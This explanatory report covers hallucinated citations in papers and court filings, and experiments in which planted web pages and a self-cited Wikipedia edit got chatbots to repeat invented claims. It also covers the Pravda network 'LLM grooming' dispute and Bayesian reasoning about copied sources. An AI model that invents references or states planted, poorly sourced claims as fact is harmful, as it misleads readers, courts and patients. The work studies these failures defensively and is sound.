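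The comparison flagged suspect citations in 2,950 papers. The team looked these up and confirmed a hallucinated citation in 295 of the papers, so a count based on title matching alone would have been ten times too high. Of the 295 papers, 20 date from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had a confirmed hallucinated citation. These included 105 papers in the main programme and its companion volume, *Findings*, so the problem was not confined to workshops.

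That share is about ten times the one in 277 that Topaz and colleagues found in biomedicine a few months later. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the fields, since Zhao and colleagues also found high rates in computer science.

Screening removes some invented references but lets most of them through. Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate of hallucinated citations in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected than in accepted ones. But they estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated citations got past the moderators, who do not systematically check references. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. Rates were lower in journals in the top tenth by scientific impact and higher in those in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

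Invented references are hard to catch partly because most affected papers contain so few. Of the 2,810 papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged, 2,564 contained only one or two. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random will miss it seven times out of eight. The author names can also make an invented reference look genuine. When Zhao and colleagues could link the names in an invented arXiv reference to real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than the authors in comparable genuine references. A reviewer is likely to recognise such names and not check the reference.

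### How much of this is due to AI?

In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said that an AI app he was using to polish his own manuscript had inserted a fake reference. It passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed. No one has similar first-hand knowledge of how the references in the audits got into their papers.

The evidence for AI as the main cause is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated citations in arXiv subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested more use of language models. The correlation was 0.441, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same tendency. Chatbots supplying the references would explain this pattern, but it could also arise if authors in a hurry both use chatbots more and check their references less.

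The rise in invented references only loosely matches the timing of chatbots' release. Topaz and colleagues point out that chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days to appear. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 is only June 2023, a year before the steep rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later start reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that find and insert references automatically. They did not test this. If they are right, search tools have contributed to the problem that some people expect them to solve.

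Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may account for some of the rise. Topaz and colleagues found the same two authors at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. But paper mills can also use chatbots, so signs of a paper mill do not rule out AI use. Other authors may have copied an invented reference from an earlier paper or an index without using AI. For this reason, Sakai and colleagues argue that a hallucinated citation alone does not prove AI use, and they oppose automatic penalties.

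### Invented cases in court

Courts faced the problem before most journals did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the judge and the airline's side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more bogus citations. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

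Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 at the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. These totals imply that the database has grown by about five cases a day in 2026, roughly twice its pace in the second half of 2025, but that its growth is no longer accelerating.

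Not every entry involves an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in such filings by LawDistrict, a legal services company. Invented citations made up 53%, while 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. More of the American entries involve people representing themselves (885) than lawyers (587). In most of the lawyers' cases the database does not identify the AI tool, so the attribution to AI is often inferred here as well.

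The count doesn't measure how common invented cases are among all filings, because the database leaves out fakes that nobody challenges. But lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases an opponent cites. Journal reviewers have no such incentive, and an invented reference in a paper can go unnoticed for years.

### What happens after discovery

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Publishers had acted on the other 45 or so, but Topaz told CBS News that none of the mistakes had been corrected or retracted, so the action may have concerned something else. Many of the papers were less than a year old, and their publishers may not have known about the references.

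Editors also disagree about what they should do. In a commentary on the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argue that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision depends on what the reference supports. Topaz would likewise retract a paper whose conclusions depend on invented references, and mentions one in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, but he thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones.

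A correction has to deal with the claim as well as the reference. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases after they came to light, but left the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. Vaquill reports that in December 2025 the American court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. A medical paper has the same problem if an editor removes an invented trial from the reference list but leaves the sentence about its result.

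### How an invented reference acquires a record

Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for old books with no online copy, but it means an invented reference can get its own entry. Another author who searches for the title then finds it in a trusted index, imports its details into reference-management software and cites it. The next person to search sees a work that other researchers have apparently read.

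Sakai and colleagues found that "Distraction-based attack prompts", a paper attributed to Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang at ACL 2024, does not exist. The conference published no such paper by these authors, and the team found none with a similar title. Yet Google Scholar had an entry for it, and at least two papers cited it. The researchers who cited it could have copied the reference from Google Scholar in good faith, but they cannot have read the paper.

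Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens by counting references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists as cited by other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives. Topaz says that some of the fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit already appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. A doctor who reads only the review is unlikely to notice them.

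Errors in genuine references spread in the same way. Sakai and colleagues found a wrong arXiv identifier for a real OpenAI report in hundreds of later citations. Retraction Watch's article on the *Lancet* audit swaps two digits, giving the number of fabricated references as 4,406 instead of 4,046. Anyone who cites the article without checking the audit letter will repeat the error.

### "Endemic in 170 countries"

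Repetition can also make a claim look established when every reference cited for it is real. Brucellosis is a bacterial infection that people catch mainly from livestock and unpasteurised dairy products. Recent medical writing reports that it occurs in more than 170 countries, and a stronger version of the claim is that it is endemic in 170. The stronger version would leave only about two dozen countries where it is not endemic.

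Whether this is true depends first on what "endemic" means. *What do we really know about brucellosis diagnosis in livestock worldwide?*, a systematic review, counts a country as endemic for a species of the bacterium if it officially reported that species in its livestock in at least three of the five years from 2014 to 2018. Countries that sent no information form a separate group. The reports are self-assessments, and governments do not have to explain which tests they used. A different rule or treatment of missing reports would give a different number of endemic countries.

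The figure of 170 cannot have come from the World Organisation for Animal Health count described in the review *Bovine brucellosis*. That count covered 156 countries from 1996 to 2014 and separated those where the disease was enzootic (the equivalent of endemic for animals) from those that had been free of it for at least three years and those that had been free throughout. Even if the disease had been enzootic in all 156, the total would be 14 short. This does not prove that 170 is wrong, since the count is old, omits some countries and concerns animals.

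The same review also contains a much looser statement, that brucellosis is prevalent throughout the world except in ten named countries. Anyone who reads it will find the figure of 170 believable and may see no need to look for a count.

The claim attached to a number like this can get stronger each time it is copied. Suppose one author writes that 170 countries and regions have reported brucellosis at some time. A second author cites the first but leaves out "and regions". A third cites the second and changes "have reported" to "endemic in". A fourth finds three published papers that seem to confirm each other and cites them all, although all three go back to one source. This is a circular citation. Checking that the three papers exist would not reveal the error, and neither would comparing the fourth author's sentence with the third paper, because the two match exactly. A reader would have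 to follow the references back to the first paper to find that it never said "endemic".

A chatbot could contribute at any of these steps, by repeating a phrase common in its training data or by retrieving one of the papers and citing it accurately. Readers cannot tell from the published wording whether one did, because an author who copied the sentence from an older introduction could produce the same text. Establishing that chatbots were the cause would require finding the earliest paper with the claim and obtaining drafts or chat records from the authors who repeated it. If the claim was in print before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT can only have helped to spread it. The brucellosis figure shows how repetition can take the place of a source, but without such evidence the role of chatbots in it remains unproven.

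## How does a planted page become a chatbot's answer?

A claim like the brucellosis figure gains support slowly, as authors copy it from one another, but a false web page can reach a chatbot's answer within a day, before any editor has looked at it. Since 2024 a research team, a BBC journalist, a security writer and a software company have each tested this with a harmless made-up claim, and in every test at least some chatbots repeated it as fact. Claims about the war in Ukraine have also started a dispute over whether a Russian network publishes pages for chatbots to find.

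### From the page to the context

Before the false page about a bridge closure in the earlier example can affect an answer, a crawler has to find it. A crawler is a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches, so it may take longer to find a new site that has no links pointing to it. The search company then adds the copy to its index, which lists the pages where each word occurs, like the index of a book. Many search systems also store a numerical summary of each page's meaning, so a question about a "shut" bridge can match a page about a "closed" one.

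When a resident asks about the bridge, the chatbot typically turns the question into one or more short search queries. The search software finds matching pages and ranks them by signals such as how well the wording fits, how recent the page is and how many other sites link to it. The top few results go into the model's context, often as excerpts, and the model summarises them in its answer.

Ranking is usually the main obstacle for an unknown site. If the software passes on the top k results, the false page is included only when fewer than k pages rank above it. Thousands of pages could fill those places for a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, but there may be only three pages besides the false one for a question about a small town's footbridge. With k = 5, all four go into the context, even if the false page ranks last.

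Researchers call a question a data void when few or no reliable pages exist for it, so one new page can dominate the results. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, apply the idea to chatbots that search the web. A false page on such a question needs no reputation to reach the chatbot's context, which may contain nothing that contradicts it. What the model learned in training is unlikely to help either, because the subject is so obscure.

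A void is specific to a question, so even a well-covered subject can contain one. In the earlier example, the council's notice covered the bridge's closure but left a void about its reopening date. Anyone who invents a name also creates a void, because no one has yet written an honest page that contains it.

### Bixonimania, an invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching students about language models and wanted a clear example of how text on the web ends up in the models' answers. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they spread it in early 2024 through two preprints and two posts on Medium, a site where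 anyone can publish.

The team made the hoax easy to spot. The ending "-mania" is a psychiatric term, so no eye doctor would choose it. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. In the preprints, the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one of them it stated that the entire paper is made up.

| Date | Event |
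|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The first blog post on bixonimania appears |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The team posts the first preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | The team posts the second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes a paper that presents bixonimania as real |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
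| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Osmanovic Thunström has said she did not expect preprints, which she calls "academia's sort of tabloids", to carry so much weight. But the dates suggest that the first answers did not depend on them. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of April, and the second came too late for any answer given that month. The two posts on an open blogging site had already been up for weeks and were probably enough to produce those answers.

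Retrieval is also a more likely route than training. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so a blog post from March is very unlikely to have been in the training data of a chatbot that people were using in April.

The wording of an answer can also help show whether it came from a planted source. Copilot's answer described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model could write about any unfamiliar disease name. Gemini's answer gave the cause as "excessive exposure to blue light", which nobody could guess from the name. Unless the user's question had mentioned blue light, that detail must have come from the planted text. Only an answer with such a detail can show that a planted source was used, because a model can also hallucinate a description of a disease that no page mentions.

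Some of these answers responded to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The second group is more troubling, because a patient could receive the false diagnosis without having heard the word. There is little research on dark circles under the eyes, despite wide public interest. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) contrasts roughly 100 indexed articles on the condition with 150 million search results on treatments for it. The fake pages may have had little serious competition on the narrower question of blue light.

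A study of 250 patients by Banchhor and colleagues, published in the journal *Cureus*, presents the hoax condition as real. It states that bixonimania is "an emerging form" of dark circles linked to blue light, and that research on the mechanism is under way. The claim fit their own data, in which patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases.

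A chatbot may have supplied the reference, but an author who glanced at an abstract could have written the same sentence. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, has a title that ends with the joke "an r-BS design". Its abstract, however, opens soberly, describing a recently identified skin condition and a randomised trial with 50 participants, some of whom received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. It gives the light's wavelength as 500 to 700 nanometres, which covers green to red but not blue, though few readers would notice. Search software that passes on only the best-matching excerpt could easily select a passage like this one and leave out the acknowledgements, which mention the Starship Enterprise and would have revealed the hoax.

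*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. On 10 April, three days after *Nature*'s report, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for almost two years, during which chatbots kept suggesting bixonimania to people who listed its symptoms. After the report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Because of the publicity, a search for the name now leads to news stories and a Wikipedia article that call the disease fake.

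Smithsonian magazine gives examples of answers but no rates. Without a count of the questions that did not lead to bixonimania, we can't tell how often the hoax worked. It would also have helped if the team had asked the same chatbots about a second invented disease with no pages about it, as a control. This would have shown how much of the response came from chatbots going along with an unfamiliar word.

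### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, heard from the search specialist Lily Ray that people could influence chatbots just by publishing a post on their own website. Early in 2026 he tried it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He posted a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. He put himself first, followed by real reporters who had given permission and some he had made up. He says in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

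The ranking appeared too quickly to have come from training, so it must have come through retrieval. Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During the interview, his host Kendra Pierre-Louis typed the subject into Google. The AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary search results, included Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria Rodriguez of Miami, both of whom Germain had invented. This small replication adds some support because someone else ran the search and her query did not contain the officers' names.

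Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the answers still named Germain. He suspects that his page had gained too much support by then from a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can help it in search, because the debunking contains the same words and links. The bixonimania coverage had the opposite effect, perhaps because its headlines say that the disease is invented. Both explanations are guesses, and Germain could not remember whether Notopoulos's answer came from Google or ChatGPT.

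Germain told Scientific American that companies use the same method on subjects that matter. He recalled a study in which ChatGPT was asked about the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a list where a company had ranked itself first. He also found answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online. These examples cast some doubt on the idea that planted pages need a data void, since many pages already cover product recommendations. A page written to match the question may enter the model's context despite many competing pages, particularly if independent reviewers have not answered that exact question.

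An ordinary search engine would also have shown Germain's page to anyone who asked. But he points out that a reader who sees that the ranking comes from his own website can work out why he is ranked first. A chatbot states the claim in its own voice, and few people follow the link, if there is one. The experiment shows only that a chatbot can repeat a planted claim. Germain doesn't say how many questions he asked, and there was no true answer about hot-dog eating among journalists for his page to displace.

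### One website and one Wikipedia edit

Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, planted a false claim on his own website and on Wikipedia. *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain* explains that he chose 6 Nimmt!, a real card game from 1994 that has no world championship as far as he knows. He registered a website for about $12 and posted a press release on it saying he had won the world championship in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the win to Wikipedia's article on the game and cited his own site as the source. The work took about twenty minutes.

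Stoner estimated that perhaps ten meaningful pages on the whole internet addressed who the champion was. He asked several chatbots and published screenshots of answers that named him. He does not say how many trials he ran or list any failures, so the screenshots show only that some chatbots repeated the claim at least once.

This is a circular citation in its simplest form. The Wikipedia paragraph and the press release agree because Stoner wrote both. He argues that the apparent agreement made the claim credible to the models. But search engines rank Wikipedia highly, so the edit may have helped mainly by getting the claim into the context, regardless of the citation's effect on the model. His test cannot distinguish the two explanations because he did not try the website alone and the Wikipedia paragraph alone. Germain's result suggests that a single page can be enough when nothing contradicts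 it.

The false paragraph stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until Stoner published his account in 2026, and then disappeared within minutes. Editors can evidently remove such a claim quickly once they know about it. But the topic was obscure, which made the question easy to dominate and also meant that few knowledgeable people were likely to read the paragraph before Stoner's account.

### Xarumei, the paperweight company

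The most detailed of the four tests comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving a website's ranking in search results. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) describes creating a website for Xarumei, a fictional maker of luxury paperweights. He had xAI's model Grok write 56 questions about the company, most of them based on false premises, such as that a celebrity had endorsed its products. He then asked eight AI products these questions.

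In the first round, Xarumei's own website was the only source. Before the second round, Makosiewicz added an official page of questions and answers, which denied various rumours and declined to disclose business details. At about the same time he published three fake accounts of the company:

- A glossy blog post gave Xarumei 23 artisans in "Nova City", California, and celebrity customers.
- A supposed insider on the discussion site Reddit described a workshop in Seattle with 11 artisans and a founder called Robert Martinez.
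- An "investigation" on Medium exposed some of the more obvious falsehoods, then supplied a founder called Jennifer Lawson, a warehouse in Portland and production figures, all equally false.

The three accounts contradicted one another and the official page. Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions again and graded the answers himself.

| Product | First round, official site only | Second round, with the official answers and three fakes |
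|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | 53 or 54 of 56 answers acceptable | Planted claims in under 7% of answers; official page cited in 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said that the brand did not exist; did not use the site | No change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often would not treat the brand as real | Planted claims in 37% to 39% of answers |
| Google's AI Mode | Often would not treat the brand as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
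| Perplexity | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Planted claims in 37% to 39% of answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Coped with neutral questions, failed on leading ones | Blended all three fakes |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with inventions | Gave false founders, cities and production figures as fact |

The percentages are less dramatic than Makosiewicz's description of them. Perplexity's 39% is 22 answers out of 56, yet he calls the chatbot "fully manipulated". Not every error came from a planted page. One answer reported that sales had risen by about 230% around Black Friday. He had not published that figure anywhere, so it was an ordinary hallucination, prompted by a question that assumed a rise in sales.

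Claude's perfect record in avoiding the fakes also calls for caution, because Claude never used any of the Xarumei pages, true or false. Its answers therefore don show how it would have handled them. Gemini and AI Mode also failed to find the company at first, although Google and Bing had indexed the official site weeks before, so a page can be indexed without reaching the model's context. In the second round, when the search was returning a detailed story, Gemini confidently placed the company in Portland, with no sign of its earlier doubt.

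Makosiewicz concludes that "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false". Roger Montti disputes this in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading. One was about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights, which assumes that the company exists, makes glass paperweights and has a known defect rate. On the official page, Xarumei declined to give details such as staff numbers, production and location, while the fake pages supplied them. The design favoured the fakes because a system built to answer questions will use the pages that contain answers.

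Montti also argues that the models had no true answer to find, because Xarumei does not exist. Its "official" website was also invented and lacked the history, reviews and links that identify a real company's site. On this view, Perplexity may have been sensible to assume that the user had misspelled Xiaomi.

The objection to the questions is sound, and it limits what a real company with years of coverage can learn from the test, but it does not excuse the answers. When sources place a company in three different cities, an accurate summary would report the disagreement. The conflicting accounts had evidently reached Grok's context, because one of its answers put Xarumei in Portland and dismissed the claims about Nova City and Seattle, without any good reason for the choice. Another response was possible, since ChatGPT's answers often cited the official page's refusal to disclose a detail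 and did not supply one.

The experiment does not show why the Medium story did best. Makosiewicz thinks it gained credibility by first exposing the other fakes, but it may simply have matched the questions better because it discussed the rumours in them. A fairer test would also try the reverse, with the details on the official page and the refusals on the fake ones. The official answers and the fakes went online together, so their effects cannot be separated. Ahrefs also has an interest in the result, since the article advises companies to publish more official detail and monitor AI products' answers about them, and recommends an Ahrefs tool for the purpose.

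### The dispute over the Pravda network

Nobody else had written about Xarumei or hot-dog contests among journalists. Propaganda about Ukraine is a harder test for planted pages because it has to compete with thousands of reporters and fact-checkers. The argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites do no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

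The dispute began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The report found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez say the network is deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers.

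Their case for intent rests partly on how much the network publishes. It put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. Publishing so much for so few readers makes more sense if the intended audience is machines. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow and told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among propagandists, but a plan from the people who run the network would be stronger evidence.

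The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had already suggested the same aim in February 2025 and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its members were more careful about motive in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they wrote of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

Alyukov and colleagues tested whether grooming or data voids better explained such answers. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They asked each chatbot each question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

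| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| False claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

If the citations had been spread evenly over the questions, about eight would have fallen in the middle row, but none did. The 20 in the bottom row came from questions about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, with details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when they have little else to cite. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that NewsGuard's question about whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social drew no Pravda citations.

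A later, informal retest points to the same conclusion. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT and Copilot had rejected the Truth Social claim as false and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checkers had written about that question, so it was no longer a void, if it had ever been one.

The two figures, 33% and 5%, come from different questions and different sets of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard did not publish its audit's full list of questions or grading rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. That way of counting could explain much of the gap. In their own data, only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim.

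About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. A reader could conclude that the matter was unsettled and that the site was a normal news outlet.

The 5% figure is also weakly supported because the study used only 13 questions. Each accounts for 32 answers, or nearly 8% of the total. A fourteenth question that misled every chatbot every time would have raised the rate from 5% to almost 12%. The small number of questions is one reason Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary.

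A more basic difficulty is that both explanations can apply to the same answer. Grooming describes what a publisher is trying to do, and a data void describes why a search returns the publisher's page. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could aim at particular voids, but they doubt that this one does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western outlets have covered the subject. That is a good argument against careful targeting but a weaker one against flooding, since a network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will fill some voids without aiming at them. Lawfare allows for both explanations, and distinguishes direct attempts to corrupt chatbots from false stories that end up in search results after many sites have repeated them.

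The data-void account also explains the citations better than the false answers. Copilot produced nearly all the links to Pravda sites, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so most of those 21 answers did not rest on a Pravda link. Other websites may have carried the same stories, or the claims may already have been in the models' weights. Alyukov and colleagues consider hallucination unlikely, because different chatbots supported the same false claims in answer to the same questions. Repeating the questions with search turned off would have helped, since any planted claim that still appeared would have had to come from the weights.

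Neither study measures how often ordinary users encounter such claims. Both teams started from falsehoods they knew the network had published, and few people ask a chatbot about a named laboratory in Armenia. To estimate exposure, researchers would need to know what people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues call on AI companies to release aggregated chatbot usage data.

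## Why can fabricated sources that agree with one another persuade a model?

Agreement between sources is normally good evidence, because people who look into a question separately are more likely to agree if they have found the truth. It is much weaker evidence when the sources share an origin. Stoner's press release and his Wikipedia paragraph agreed because he wrote both, and the papers in the brucellosis example agreed because their authors had copied one another. A model that treats such sources as independent can state a claim with confidence when there is hardly any evidence for it.

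### What three sources are worth

Suppose a claim starts out improbable, with odds of 1 to 99, which is a probability of 1%. Suppose also that a page stating the claim is five times likelier to appear if the claim is true. For instance, half of all true claims of this kind might get such a page, but only a tenth of false ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new odds:

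new odds = old odds × P(page appears | claim true) / P(page appears | claim false)

One page raises the odds to 5 to 99, or about 5%. If two more authors investigate separately and publish the same claim, each of their pages multiplies the odds by five again:

1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99, a probability of about 56%

Now suppose the other two authors simply copied the first page, and would have done so whether or not it was true. Once the first page exists, the copies are equally likely to appear either way, so each multiplies the odds by one:

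1/99 × 5 × 1 × 1 = 5/99, a probability of about 5%

| Where the three pages came from | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate investigations | 5 × 5 × 5 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| Two separate investigations and a copy | 5 × 5 × 1 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| One investigation and two copies | 5 × 1 × 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| One person who would have written all three anyway | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |

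The bottom row describes a planted claim. Someone who wants people to believe the claim will write pages supporting it even if it is false, so the pages don't indicate whether it is true.

The error grows with the number of copies. A reader who mistook ten copies for ten separate investigations would calculate odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of the claim, when the correct odds are still 5 to 99.

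Many real copies add a little evidence, because an editor may check a story before reprinting it. If a newspaper reprints 90% of the true stories it receives and 60% of the false ones, its reprint multiplies the odds that a story is true by 1.5. Two such reprints would raise the probability from 5% to about 10%, still far below 56%.

The text of the pages may not show which row of the table applies. Identical wording suggests copying, but a paraphrase removes that clue. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a program that finds near-duplicate articles by comparing short runs of words. They edited 200 news articles the way client newspapers edit agency copy, cutting the credit, the opening line and the ending, and the program linked 92% of them to the originals. It linked none of the versions that three language models produced by rewriting the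 same articles.

### Common origins and circular citation

Most copying in the news is legitimate. Metales and colleagues ran their program on 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. With help from an AI assistant, they classified 150 of the matched pairs. In 52 pairs both outlets carried the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 one had licensed the other's material or both had licensed it from a third party. Eight pairs reproduced a press release and one came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches that shared only standard text such as login notices. When the team removed that text before matching, the share of articles with a near-copy did not change.

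The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so many articles' partners were missing. Chatbots have made paraphrasing almost effortless since 2019, so matching words would probably catch a smaller part of the copying today.

Under the long-standing newsroom rule that a story needs two sources, an agency report printed in 40 newspapers counts as one. Metales and colleagues also distinguish copying from collusion, in which outlets coordinate on a false claim without copying each other's text. Colluding outlets can publish accounts that differ in wording, detail and emphasis, so comparing the texts is even less likely to expose collusion than copying.

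Circular citation also makes sources look independent of one another. How strongly their agreement supports a claim depends on how many separate investigations the references lead back to.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this into a test that a language model can apply to the sources behind an answer. The model groups the sources by "evidence root", the place where somebody gathered the information, and the answer passes only if its cited sources have at least two roots. Two reporters who each attend a bridge inspection count as two roots, even though they describe the same event. A summary of several outlets' reports adds no root, and neither does a paraphrase or a second channel of the same organisation. By this test, the papers in the brucellosis example have one root between them. The model can group sources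 correctly only if the retrieved text reveals where each author got the information, and whoever plants a source is likely to conceal that.

### Coherence and truth

Philosophers have studied the same problem under the name of coherence, which roughly means how well a set of statements fits together. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". A liar could tell countless false stories, so two liars are unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

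Agreement on details is so persuasive because it rarely happens by chance. Two strangers guessing the name of a company's obscure founder would be very unlikely to give the same one. But if one copied the other, the match is unsurprising. A shared mistake can reveal copying, as when hundreds of papers gave the same wrong identifier for an OpenAI report.

Laurence BonJour went further than Lewis in 1985 and argued that agreement could justify a belief even if no witness had any credibility alone, so long as the witnesses were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, which Olsson (2025) wrote and recently revised, explains why this fails in the standard probabilistic model. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports of it. Independence means that once we fix whether A is true, one report does not change the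 probability of the other:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

A lack of individual credibility means that neither report alone changes the probability of A:

P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A)

Together these conditions imply that P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). Each report multiplies the odds of A by one, so the two together leave the odds unchanged. Agreement therefore can't create support when neither report provides any, but it does raise the probability of A when the reports are independent and each has some credibility, as in the top row of the table above.

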